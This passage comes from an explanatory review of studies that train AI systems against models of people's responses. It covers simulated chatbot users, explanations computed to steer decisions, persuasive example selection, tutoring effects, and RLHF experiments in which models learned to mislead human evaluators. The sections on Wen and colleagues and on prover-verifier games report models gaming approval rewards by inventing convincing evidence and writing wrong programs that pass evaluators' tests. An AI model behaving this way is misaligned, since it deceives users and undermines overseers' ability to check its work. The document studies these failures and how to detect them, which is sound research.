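The first and last factors are known exactly. The human model supplies only the middle one, and only for displays close to those people have just seen. It can be badly wrong about very different displays, and even about the size of an improvement, as long as the resulting change helps real people too. Hilgard and colleagues found that people's decisions could improve even when the human model did not fit them especially well. But the more the displays change in one round, the wider the range of displays on which the model has to be right, so the procedure returns to people and retrains the model.

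The first experiment used clouds of 40 points in three dimensions. The points form an X or an O when seen from one direction but look like noise from most others. Twelve computer science students saw flat projections of the clouds and had to say which letter each contained. After every 15 answers, the program retrained its model of that student and rotated the projection. The students never learned which of their answers were right.

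Average accuracy rose from 68% in the first round of the test phase to 91% in the fifth, and nine of the twelve students reached 100%. Some of the final projections suited a particular student. For example, a student who associated straight lines with X could lead the program to a projection in which X contained many points along a line. The researchers also noticed that people could find a projection unintelligible even when a computer could use it to classify every cloud correctly, so optimising for the machine's accuracy would not have helped the students.

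The experiment had no control group that repeated the task with an unchanged projection, so practice may explain part of the gain. The program also stopped once a student had answered all 15 questions correctly, so a lucky round could not be followed by a worse one. Still, a rise of 23 points without any feedback is large. The task was easy for the optimiser because it adjusted only the six numbers of a projection, which left little room to exploit errors in the human model.

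The second experiment used real loans, about half of which had ended in default. Workers recruited online saw the main facts of an application and decided whether to approve it. They also saw a computer-generated face beside the facts, which represented an algorithmic assistant and whose expression varied in features such as happiness, trustworthiness and age. A network chose the expression from the loan data. The researchers trained the network over six rounds on a total of about 6,000 decisions, recruiting new workers for each round.

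| Information | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Loan data only | 57.5% |
| Loan data and the trained face | 69% |
| Loan data and an algorithm's estimate of the risk | about 70% |
| Algorithm alone | 73% |

In the first round, when the expressions were still arbitrary, people did worse with the face than without it. The final round used loans not used in training, so the improvement was not limited to familiar cases. But after six rounds the face worked only about as well as a plain number, and people would have done better still by always following the algorithm. Hilgard and colleagues wanted to know whether people would use an abstract display while still thinking for themselves, not whether it would beat the number. Of those who saw the face, 83% said they relied on the loan data at least as much as on the advice, compared with 47% of those who saw the number.

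A simulation in the same paper shows where the method could do better than ordinary advice. Simulated doctors combined an algorithm's risk score with how long the patient had waited before coming to hospital, which the algorithm did not know. The most accurate formula on its own was right 89% of the time. But it already used income and race as rough clues to the wait, so doctors who always added their own knowledge counted the wait twice and were right only 67% of the time. A formula trained against a model of these doctors left out the clues, and accuracy rose to 100%. Real doctors would be less predictable than the four simple rules the researchers tried.

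### Identical assistants, different simulated users

A chatbot has billions of parameters and its user can write anything, which leaves far more room for error than with a projection or a face. Suh and colleagues isolated the effect of the simulated user by keeping everything else in the training the same. They used reinforcement learning to train each assistant from a copy of the same small language model, with three billion parameters, against a different simulated user.

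In each training step, the assistant and the simulated user held 320 conversations, five for each opening request, with up to five exchanges per conversation. Two language models that knew the user's goal scored each conversation from 0 to 10, and training made the assistant more likely to reply as it had in the higher-scoring conversations. One training run took about 300 steps, or roughly 100,000 conversations, which is too many for a developer to hold with real people.

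The simplest simulated user had only a role and a goal. A second version took the first message of each conversation from a real person's chat with ChatGPT, and a third added personas. The fourth also began with a real message, but was fine-tuned on about 269,000 recorded conversations to write the later ones.

For the final test, 283 people wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. At each of at least five turns they saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side, chose the one they preferred and explained why. The conversation then continued from the chosen reply. Ties count as half a win in these results:

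| Comparison | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing user, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user, against trained with role-playing user | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

After three days of training against the role-playing user, people liked the assistant no better than the original. Training against the fine-tuned user improved the assistant moderately, but people still preferred the untrained assistant's reply about four times in ten. Participants often described the improved assistant's writing as personal and natural, though they liked it less when they wanted something short.

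The study measured people's preferences, not whether they finished tasks sooner with one assistant than with the other. It could hardly have measured speed, because people had two replies to read at every turn. From the second turn onwards, each assistant was also continuing a conversation that the other had partly written, which makes the study a weaker test of how either would handle a whole conversation alone.

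The only role-playing user in the study with people was the simplest one, which invents its opening messages as well as its later ones and so differs from the fine-tuned user in two ways. A benchmark can roughly separate the effects of these two differences. Suh and colleagues gave every assistant 1,024 real conversations to continue. Three language models not used in the training checked each reply against a list of requirements, and the assistant that met more of them won the comparison.

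| Simulated user in training | Wins against untrained assistant | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 51.1% |
| Role-playing | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-playing, real first message | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-playing, real first message and personas | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned, real first message | 68.4% | 61.5% |

By this measure, real opening messages account for over a third of the difference between the simplest role-playing user and the fine-tuned one. Repeating the training with a smaller assistant gave the same order. But the benchmark comes from the same collection of chats as the fine-tuned user's training data, which may favour that user. The advantage was also largest in creative writing, the type of task on which people judged the assistants, and absent in maths and programming.

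The assistant trained against the role-playing user with personas won 61.3% of comparisons with the untrained assistant when that user ran on the original model of 14 billion parameters, and 63.3% when it ran on a newer model of 32 billion, a difference within the margin of error. Assistants trained against fine-tuned users with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters won 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0%. Fine-tuning on recorded messages can teach a larger model more about how people write, whereas a larger role-playing model probably just writes more fluently, which does not make it more like a person.

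Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without any simulated user. It was given the beginning of a real conversation, wrote the next reply, and was rewarded for that reply alone. On the benchmark, this assistant beat every one trained against a role-playing user and tied with the one trained against the fine-tuned user. The benchmark suits this method because it also tests a single reply to a real conversation. Even so, a developer who has recorded conversations but no good simulated user may do better to train on the recordings than to have a language model play the user.

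The resemblance between simulated and real messages would only partly have predicted these results. Similarity in meaning, message length and when users stopped roughly matched the ranking of the trained assistants, but similarity in word length and capitalisation did not.

### Testing with an unfamiliar simulated user

During training, the assistant trained against the role-playing user improved its score with that user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. A developer who tested it only with that simulated user would have reported a large improvement and missed the failure.

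Suh and colleagues therefore tested every assistant with simulated users it had not trained with. None of the assistants had trained with one of these users, which was a model fine-tuned on a later set of chats, mostly with newer versions of ChatGPT. The table gives each assistant's gain over the untrained assistant, in points out of 100.

| Simulated user in training | Gain with the same user | Gain with the new user |
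|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 20.0 | 11.9 |
| Role-playing, real first message | 23.5 | 13.6 |
| Role-playing, real first message and personas | 20.7 | 15.7 |
| Fine-tuned, real first message | 21.6 | 21.7 |

The gains with the same simulated user are nearly equal, so they provide almost no evidence of which assistant people will prefer. The gains with the new simulated user rank the assistants in the same order as the benchmark, and this order matches the results of the study of real people for the two assistants it tested. When an assistant loses much of its gain with an unfamiliar simulated user, the developer has reason to suspect that it has adapted to one user's habits.

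With the fine-tuned user, the assistant trained against a role-playing user with real opening messages also fell further behind at each turn, so a test that stops after one or two messages could miss most of the gap. With a role-playing user, the gap stayed about the same as conversations went on.

The test with the new simulated user was still too lenient. The assistant trained against the simplest role-playing user kept a gain of 11.9 points, although people saw no improvement. One likely reason is that the same two judges scored the conversations in training and in this test. If training had taught the assistant to write in a way that those judges overrate, changing the user would not reveal it. Passing the test is also weaker evidence of improvement for the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user, because that user and the new one both learned from chats collected on the same website.

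### An assistant that saved users time

*CollabLLM* did measure how long people took. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, wanted an assistant that asks useful questions early instead of guessing what the user wants. Ordinary training rewards each reply by itself, so a question that pays off only two messages later earns little. For each possible reply, the researchers therefore had GPT-4o-mini, prompted to play the user, continue the conversation for a few turns, and they rewarded the reply according to how the whole conversation turned out:

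reward = task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

The task score compares the final document, program or answer with a reference. The middle term penalizes the amount of text the user has to read and write, and λ sets how severe the penalty is. A language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between results and computation.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B in this way and recruited 201 people online to write a document with it, the original model, or the original model prompted to ask questions. Each person worked with one assistant, chosen at random, for at least eight turns. People using the trained assistant took 10.4% less time than those with the original model and 15.6% less than those with the prompted one. They were also 17.6% more satisfied, and 57% rated their document 9 or higher out of 10, compared with 39% of those using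 the original model.

This is rare evidence that training against a simulated user can save real people time. Sessions averaged 28 minutes, so the saving was about three minutes. The writers rated their own documents, so the study does not establish that other readers would have found them better. Because everyone had to complete eight turns, the results would barely have reflected an assistant's ability to finish the job in four.

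The study also shows that the amount of text is an imperfect proxy for time. In simulated document editing, the prompted model used 12% fewer tokens than the original, and the best trained versions used 20% fewer. But the two time savings together imply that people took about 6% longer with the prompted model than with the original. With only about 67 people per assistant, that difference could be chance. It could also be real, because participants complained that the prompted model kept asking the same questions, and a repeated question adds few tokens but takes time to answer.

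The trained assistant sometimes had a milder form of the same fault. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification in 53% of the ambiguous cases, compared with 16% for the original model. But it also asked in 28% of the clear cases, compared with 10% for the original. A simulated user answers every question promptly and never gets bored, so training against one may understate the burden that questions place on real users.

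Suh and colleagues adapted their role-playing prompt from Wu and colleagues but, unlike them, found no benefit to people. The two projects differ in too many ways to say why. CollabLLM trained on specific tasks with reference answers and a penalty for length, while Suh's team trained on open conversation and relied on judges alone. A score against a reference document leaves less for the assistant to exploit, so a crude simulated user may do less harm there. Wu and colleagues did not train a second assistant against a more realistic user, so their study cannot show whether one would have saved people more time.

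### Safeguards

The most direct protection is to collect fresh human data as the assistant changes. Hilgard's team did this after every round, which took about 6,000 decisions for one small network. They also reused answers from the previous round when fitting the human model, which helped in the early rounds, when new data were scarce. For chatbots, collecting fresh data would mean releasing an intermediate version to some users, adding their conversations to the simulated user's training data, and then resuming the assistant's training. Suh and colleagues recommend this, but their own simulated users stayed fixed while the assistants' replies moved away from the ChatGPT replies that the recorded people had been answering.

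A held-out simulated user costs much less, but its value depends on whether its errors differ from those of the one used in training. In the example of the 100 designs, the winner scored 3.5 but its true value was 1.8. A second predictor, equally accurate but with independent errors, would give the winner its true value of 1.8 on average. If its errors correlated with the first predictor's at 0.8, it would give the winner 3.2 on average and reveal little of the overestimate. Two simulated users made by prompting the same language model probably share most of their errors. A model fine-tuned on conversations from another source, with different judges, should share fewer. If the developer uses the held-out user for any decision during training, including when to stop, the search will start to select for its errors too.

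Developers can also limit the search. They can cap the KL divergence or stop training early. By Aouad and colleagues' bound, ten times as much preference data justifies only about 2.3 more units of divergence. Developers can also stop when the human model's predictions become too uncertain. Hilgard's team planned to end each round of the loan experiment if this uncertainty doubled, but after the first round it never did. Suh and colleagues suggest starting simulated conversations partway through real ones and continuing them for only a few turns, so that the simulated user's errors have less time to build up. However, they note that an assistant trained on very short continuations may never learn to ask a question whose benefit comes later.

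A developer cannot tell from any of these limits where the human outcome starts to fall, so the finished assistant still needs a test with people who had no part in the training. This test takes far fewer participants than using people for the whole search. Detecting a 58% preference for the new assistant over the old one with 80% power takes about 300 choices, each by a different person, or more if each person makes several. If a developer tests several finalists and releases the one that does best, its result will be too high on average, for the same reason as the score of the winning design. Testing it once more on new participants corrects this.

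## When the predicted outcome is not the user's benefit

An assistant can fail its users even if the predictor behind it makes no mistakes, because the predicted outcome may not be what users need. For example, users' agreement with the AI is easy to record, and a developer may take it as a sign that people trust good advice.

Suppose that an AI system is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases, and that a response model predicts perfectly how often people will follow its advice in two designs:

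| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| People follow right advice | 90% | 98% |
| People follow wrong advice | 50% | 90% |
| Agreement with the AI | 82% | 96.4% |
| People's accuracy | 82% | 80.4% |

A developer who maximises agreement will choose design B, although people make slightly more mistakes with it. More training data cannot help, because the predictions are already perfect. Measuring agreement with right and wrong advice separately, as in Buçinca's experiment with photographs of meals, would reveal the problem.

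### Explanations computed to change a decision

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhuoyan Li and Ming Yin used response models first to steer people and then to help them. Participants recruited online decided whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased, or whether a text was toxic. They saw an AI recommendation and an explanation made up of feature scores. The recommendation was right 62% to 86% of the time, depending on the task.

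The researchers first collected 15 decisions from each of 272 people. Some saw ordinary LIME or SHAP scores, and others saw scores that the researchers had randomly hidden or exaggerated. They then trained a small neural network for each task to predict the decision from the case, the recommendation and the scores. The networks predicted 65% to 79% of held-out decisions correctly.

Li and Yin then kept the network fixed and used gradient descent to look for the scores e that maximised

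P(person decides y* | case, recommendation, e)

where y* is the decision they wanted. The scores also had to add up to a total that supported the AI's recommendation. The search started from random numbers and never consulted the AI system, so the resulting "explanation" did not describe how the system had reached its recommendation.

To steer people, the researchers set y* by group, for example to "will reoffend" for every black defendant and "will not reoffend" for every white one. To help people, they set y* to the answer of a statistical method that combines a person's own judgement with the AI's recommendation and was generally more accurate than either alone. The tests had 1,189 participants, including those who saw ordinary explanations for comparison.

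| Task | Effect of steering | Effect of helping |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Wider gap between men and women in false positives | Higher accuracy |
| Reoffending | Wider gap between black and white defendants in false positives | Higher accuracy |
| Biased text | Wider gap between Democratic and Republican texts in false negatives | Higher accuracy |
| Toxic text | Wider gap between texts about black and white people in false positives, just short of significance | No significant change |

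A false positive here is a wrong "yes", such as predicting that someone will reoffend when they do not. Steering had a clear effect on three of the eight gaps tested, two for each task. The researchers recruited participants for the helpful version separately, so some of its benefit could come from differences in who took part. On toxic texts, people were already right more than 80% of the time with ordinary explanations, which left less room for improvement.

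Networks this inaccurate would be poor substitutes for a user study, but they were good enough to find explanations that changed real decisions. A more accurate network would presumably be better for both purposes, but its accuracy is not evidence that y* is good for the user or for the person being judged.

Participants rated the altered explanations about as transparent, useful, understandable and satisfying as the ordinary ones, whether the aim was to steer or to help. This suggests that satisfaction surveys would miss this kind of manipulation. Li and Yin go further and conclude that people generally fail to detect it. But each participant saw only one kind of explanation, so they had nothing to compare it with, and nobody asked them whether anything seemed wrong.

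Comparing people's error rates between groups would reveal the steering. A tester can check whether an explanation is genuine by changing a feature with a high score and seeing whether the AI's output changes. The helpful version would fail that test too, because it improved decisions by showing people something false, as the overstated confidence in Vodrahalli's experiments did.

### Examples chosen to inform or to persuade

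A model of people's judgement can also help them without inventing anything. *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) studied systems that show labelled examples beside a new case. Someone looking at a chest X-ray might see one example of pneumonia and one normal example, and decide which the new X-ray resembles more. An image classifier can find such examples by turning each image into a list of numbers (a representation) and measuring the distance between lists. But two images with similar lists may look quite different to a person.

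The researchers therefore showed people a reference image and asked which of two others looked more like it. They collected 4,000 such choices for butterflies and moths and 2,000 for chest X-rays. They then trained a network to classify the images and match these choices at the same time. The loss for each choice was

max(d(reference, chosen) − d(reference, rejected) + 1, 0)

where d is the distance between two representations. The loss reaches zero when the rejected image is at least one unit further from the reference than the chosen one.

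The trained network can select examples in two ways. Neutral support shows the most similar example from each class. Persuasive support shows the most similar example from the class the network predicts and the least similar example from the other class, which makes the predicted answer look obvious. The table gives the accuracy of people without special training, who saw the examples but not the network's prediction.

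| Source of the examples | Butterflies, neutral | Butterflies, persuasive | X-rays, neutral | X-rays, persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 60.5% | 79.5% | 63.8% | 77.0% |
| Human-compatible network | 95.3% | 97.8% | 79.1% | 90.0% |
| Random choice | 77.5% | – | 65.9% | – |

The ordinary classifier was about 97% accurate on its own, but its neutral examples of butterflies and moths helped people less than random examples did. Training on people's judgments of similarity made a very large difference.

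People were most accurate with persuasive support, but largely because it led them to the answer of a network that was nearly always right. In a simulation from the same paper, a simulated person who noticed only irrelevant features was right 76% of the time with neutral examples and 100% of the time with persuasive ones. The network was also right 100% of the time, so the simulated person's perfect score came entirely from the network's knowledge.

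If people follow the network equally often when it is right and when it is wrong, then people who were right on 90% of X-rays followed it about 92% of the time. If they followed a network that was right on only 70% of X-rays at the same rate, they would be right about 67% of the time. When the network is wrong, persuasive support shows the most similar example of the wrong class and the least similar example of the right one. Liu and colleagues used persuasive support only to test their representations and do not recommend it in practice.

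To measure this risk, a developer has to test people on cases that the network gets wrong. A random sample of 100 images would contain only about three such cases, so the developer would need to deliberately add more.

### Training for approval

Developers commonly train language models to score well on a reward model that predicts people's approval, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that such training raised real people's approval but hardly made the answers more correct.

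In the first of two tasks, a language model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which option was right, with the passage in front of them. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether it worked, during which they could run their own tests. The researchers used 250 questions for each task and paid more for correct verdicts.

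They trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one based on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbots' replies. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. In a pilot study, evaluators had relied on an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward predicted the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as another evaluator did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63 between evaluators. Actual correctness correlated less strongly with the verdicts, at 0.49.

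| Training reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong verdicts before | Wrong verdicts after | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

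With the first reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They had not become careless, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

The trained model's programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could still pass all the tests an evaluator wrote. One program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. On the passages, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers.

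Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness. This improved correctness, and people accepted wrong answers much less often than after training for approval. This is good evidence that the approval reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general. But the arguments about the passages were unconvincing, and people often said they were unsure, so rewarding correctness produced better answers without giving people better reasons to believe them.

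The experiment used seven-billion-parameter models that are now long out of date, so it does not show how often current assistants mislead people. It also does not show how people would do with more time, and its programming result rests on only ten evaluators. Still, it shows that a test with real people can go wrong in the same way as the predictor if it measures only their approval. To detect this problem, researchers need to count how often people accept wrong answers, which requires an independent answer key. Where no key exists, experts without a time limit can produce one for a sample of the tasks.

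### Rewarding correct answers that are easy to check

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner and Chen, 2024) also trained models to convince a checker, and people became better at checking the models' solutions to school maths problems. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" model learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" model learned to write incorrect solutions that fooled it. This training ran for several rounds.

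The important difference is in the reward. Let c be 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, and let v be the checker's estimate that the solution is correct. The table gives each reward in simplified form, with invented values of v for two solutions.

| Trained for | Reward | Wrong but persuasive (v = 0.9) | Right but hard to follow (v = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | v | 0.9 | 0.4 |
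| Correctness | c | 0 | 1 |
| Helpful model | c × v | 0 | 0.4 |
| Sneaky model | (1 − c) × v | 0.9 | 0 |

A model trained for approval gets a higher reward for the wrong solution. Training for correctness instead gives full reward for the right one, however unclear it is, and Kirchner and Chen found that such training can make solutions harder to check. Their helpful model gets no reward for a wrong solution and can raise its reward above 0.4 only by making the right solution easier for the verifier to accept. The verifier also kept learning, so a trick that fooled it in one round was less likely to work in the next, whereas the reward model in Wen's experiment stayed the same throughout.

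As training progressed, people working under time pressure became more accurate at checking the helpful model's solutions and less accurate at checking the sneaky model's. The two studies agree more than their titles suggest, because the sneaky model, like Wen's models, gained from wrong answers that looked right and became better at misleading people.

OpenAI's announcement *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that text that weak models could verify easily was also easier for people to evaluate. A weak model can therefore substitute for human evaluators during training, at least in school maths. But the method requires knowing which solutions are correct, and many requests to an assistant, such as help with a personal statement, have no reference answer to check against.

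Training a model to write solutions that are easy to check also makes it less accurate than a model trained only to be correct, a loss that *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) calls the "legibility tax". The paper proposes training one model to solve problems as accurately as possible and a second, a translator, to rewrite its solutions in a form that is easier to check. If the first model is wrong, a faithful translation should make the mistake easier to find. To confirm this, researchers would have to measure how well people check translations of both correct and incorrect solutions.

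### Performance after the help ends

In all these experiments, people still had the AI's help when researchers measured their performance. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, also measured what people could do afterwards. Participants played the end of a board game with advice from a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and then played similar positions without it. The researchers gave the chatbot the best next move and let it reveal the move if asked.

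The larger study used Othello, a game won by the player with more of the 64 discs at the end. In the first puzzle, the 111 people with the chatbot finished with an average of 27.3 discs, compared with 21.5 for the 100 people who never had it. In two later puzzles, which everyone played alone, having used the chatbot made little or no difference. The gap shrank to 0.25 discs, with a confidence interval from −0.58 to 1.09.

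Among people who used the chatbot, those who did better with it tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31). Li and colleagues classified each message to the chatbot and found a similar reversal:

| Share of a person's messages that | Correlation with score while using the chatbot | Correlation with later score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the next move | +0.38 | −0.22 |
| State the person's own thinking | −0.05 | +0.36 |

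One participant asked the chatbot "Where?!" and then "now?" four times, narrowly won the first game with 33 discs, and then averaged 24 discs playing alone. Another asked about general principles, such as whether edge squares are usually better than middle ones. This participant lost the first game badly with 19 discs and called the chatbot unhelpful, but then averaged 36 alone, which tied for the best result in the study.

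A developer who trained an assistant to raise the score in the first game would probably get one that tells users the move as fast as possible. Users' ratings might not reveal the drawback. After the later puzzles, people who had used the chatbot rated their own success higher than the others did (2.95 against 2.51 on a seven-point scale), although they had not performed significantly better.

The correlations do not show that stating one's thinking improves later play, because people who do so may simply be more attentive. The researchers' measures of earlier skill did not explain the link, but those measures barely predicted unassisted play even among people who never had the chatbot. Li and colleagues did show by experiment that a person's wording changes the chatbot's reply. When they rewrote real messages as direct requests for a move, four models gave the answer more often.

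The share of messages that state a person's thinking might serve as an early proxy for lasting skill, but a weak one. By the formula for combining predictions with measurements, a correlation of 0.36 makes measurements of 100 people about as informative as measurements of 115 people without the proxy. The share would also be a risky training target. Messages such as "Is a7 good? That's my initial thought" count as stating one's thinking, but they made a direct answer much more likely than other messages that state thinking did. An assistant trained to increase the share could get people to announce a guess before it gives them the move.

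### When a tool also trains its users

People's skills can improve while they use AI. In *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), 576 medical trainees learned to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans at a Chinese teaching hospital. The AI system outlined nodules (small growths in the lung), estimated how likely each was to be malignant, and listed features such as volume and composition.

The first experiment separated the effect of AI as a tool from its effect as a trainer. All 336 participants attended a lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten cases, then diagnosed 30 new scans. The researchers randomly decided who had the AI's output in the workshop and, separately, who had it for the 30 scans. This produced four groups of 84 people:

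| | No AI for the 30 scans | AI for the 30 scans |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop without AI | 67.8% | 75.5% |
| Workshop with AI | 71.0% | 81.3% |

The top row shows the effect of the tool, a gain of 7.7 points while people had it. The left column shows the effect of the training, a gain of 3.2 points (confidence interval 0.2 to 6.3) among people who then worked alone. The AI alone was right on 25 of the 30 scans (83.3%), slightly more than the best group.

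In the second experiment, one group of 80 people used the AI for the first 15 scans and then worked without it. They were right on 87.7% of the next 15 scans, compared with 77.8% for a group that had never had the AI, so using it had evidently taught them something. Another group saw only the outlined nodule and the probability of cancer during the workshop. They were right 82.4% of the time without the AI, so even this limited information helped.

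He et al. cite other studies in which AI assistance harmed learning. School students who practised maths with an unmodified version of GPT did worse after losing it, and developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well. He et al. suggest that the cancer trainees learned because the scan stayed in view, each person still had to make a diagnosis, and the best performers won money. This explanation is plausible and fits the Othello results, but the experiments did not vary any of these conditions.

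Average accuracy also hid two effects that matter to a hospital, which a developer would see only by counting missed cancers and false alarms separately. People who had the AI only for the 30 scans recognised about 71% of the malignant nodules, compared with 79% in the group without any AI. Their overall accuracy was still higher because they raised far fewer false alarms.

The other effect appears when several doctors decide together. He and colleagues calculated how often three people from the same group would be right by majority vote:

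| AI help | One person | Majority of three | Majority of three if errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| Workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| 30 scans only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |

After the workshop, people trained with AI were individually more accurate than those trained without it, but adding a second and third opinion improved accuracy slightly less in the AI-trained group. To detect this, researchers need to record which cases each person gets wrong as well as how many.

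None of the predictors described so far predicts how well people later perform without assistance. To train one that does, researchers would need records of people who used an assistant and then worked without it, and of comparable people who never had it. Such data cost more to collect because, with the same variation between people, detecting the trainees' lasting gain of 3.2 points takes about six times as many participants as detecting the immediate gain of 7.7. The Othello and cancer studies tested people soon after the help ended, so they do not show how much skill remains after months of using an assistant at work.
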